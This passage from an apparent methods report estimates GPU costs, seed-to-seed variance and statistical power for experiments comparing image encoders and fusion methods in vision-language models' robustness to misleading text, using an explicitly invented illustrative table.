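Using eight A100 GPUs, Westerhoff and colleagues took about 4 hours to align a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with its new encoder and 14 hours to fine-tune it. That is about 144 GPU-hours per run, or 2,880 for all 20 runs.

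Random seeds determine the starting values of new layers and the order of the training examples, so two runs of the same recipe with different seeds produce different models. Collecting more answers from one model measures that model more precisely, but doesn't show how much another run would differ.

Suppose chance differences between runs give the content effect a standard deviation of 3 points. Two runs of the same recipe could then easily differ by up to 8 points. In Westerhoff and colleagues' encoder swap, the two models' losses to misleading words differed by less than 2 points. With only one model of each kind, a difference that small doesn't show whether the encoder matters.

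The table shows invented content effects, in percentage points, averaged over five seeds.

| | Token insertion | Cross-attention |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 12 | 6 |
| SigLIP | 8 | 7 |

Cross-attention lowers the content effect by 3.5 points on average. Given the assumed variation between seeds, the 95% interval is about 2.8 points either side, so this would be reasonable evidence of an effect. SigLIP lowers it by only 1.5 points, which could be chance.

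Cross-attention also seems to help much more with CLIP (6 points) than with SigLIP (1 point). But the interval for this 5-point difference extends 5.7 points on either side, so it includes zero, and even 20 runs wouldn't be enough to show that the two components interact.

Cross-attention could increase or decrease the GPU time the experiment needs. In the Idefics2 experiments, it needed 10% more computation than token insertion to produce answers. If training also took 10% longer, the total would rise to about 3,020 GPU-hours. But Böhle and colleagues found that cross-attention processed text 21% faster during training and used about half as much memory, because the image vectors don't pass through the whole language model. At that speed, the total would fall to about 2,630 GPU-hours.

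A bigger risk is that 18 hours is too little time to train the new cross-attention layers. Böhle and colleagues trained their models for 40,000 steps on 64 newer processors. An undertrained model could look robust because it makes little use of the picture, so the experiment would also need questions that can't be answered without it.

Testing all six differences in the first table this way would take far more compute. Two options for each difference give 64 combinations, and running five seeds of each would take about 46,000 GPU-hours. A carefully chosen set of eight combinations could estimate the six separate effects in about 5,800 GPU-hours, but only if the components don't interact, which the Idefics2 results make doubtful.

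### When a ranking is enough

Someone choosing between Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL arguably only needs to know which is more robust, since they will use a whole model, not just a fusion method. A fair ranking on the kinds of images and decisions involved is then the right basis for the choice, whatever causes the difference. Such a ranking can also include closed models.

A developer who wants to build a more robust model needs to know which part to change. Adopting cross-attention because of Llama's result would probably lower scores slightly on charts and infographics. If Llama's resilience came from its frozen language model or from a missing system message, the new model would gain no robustness.
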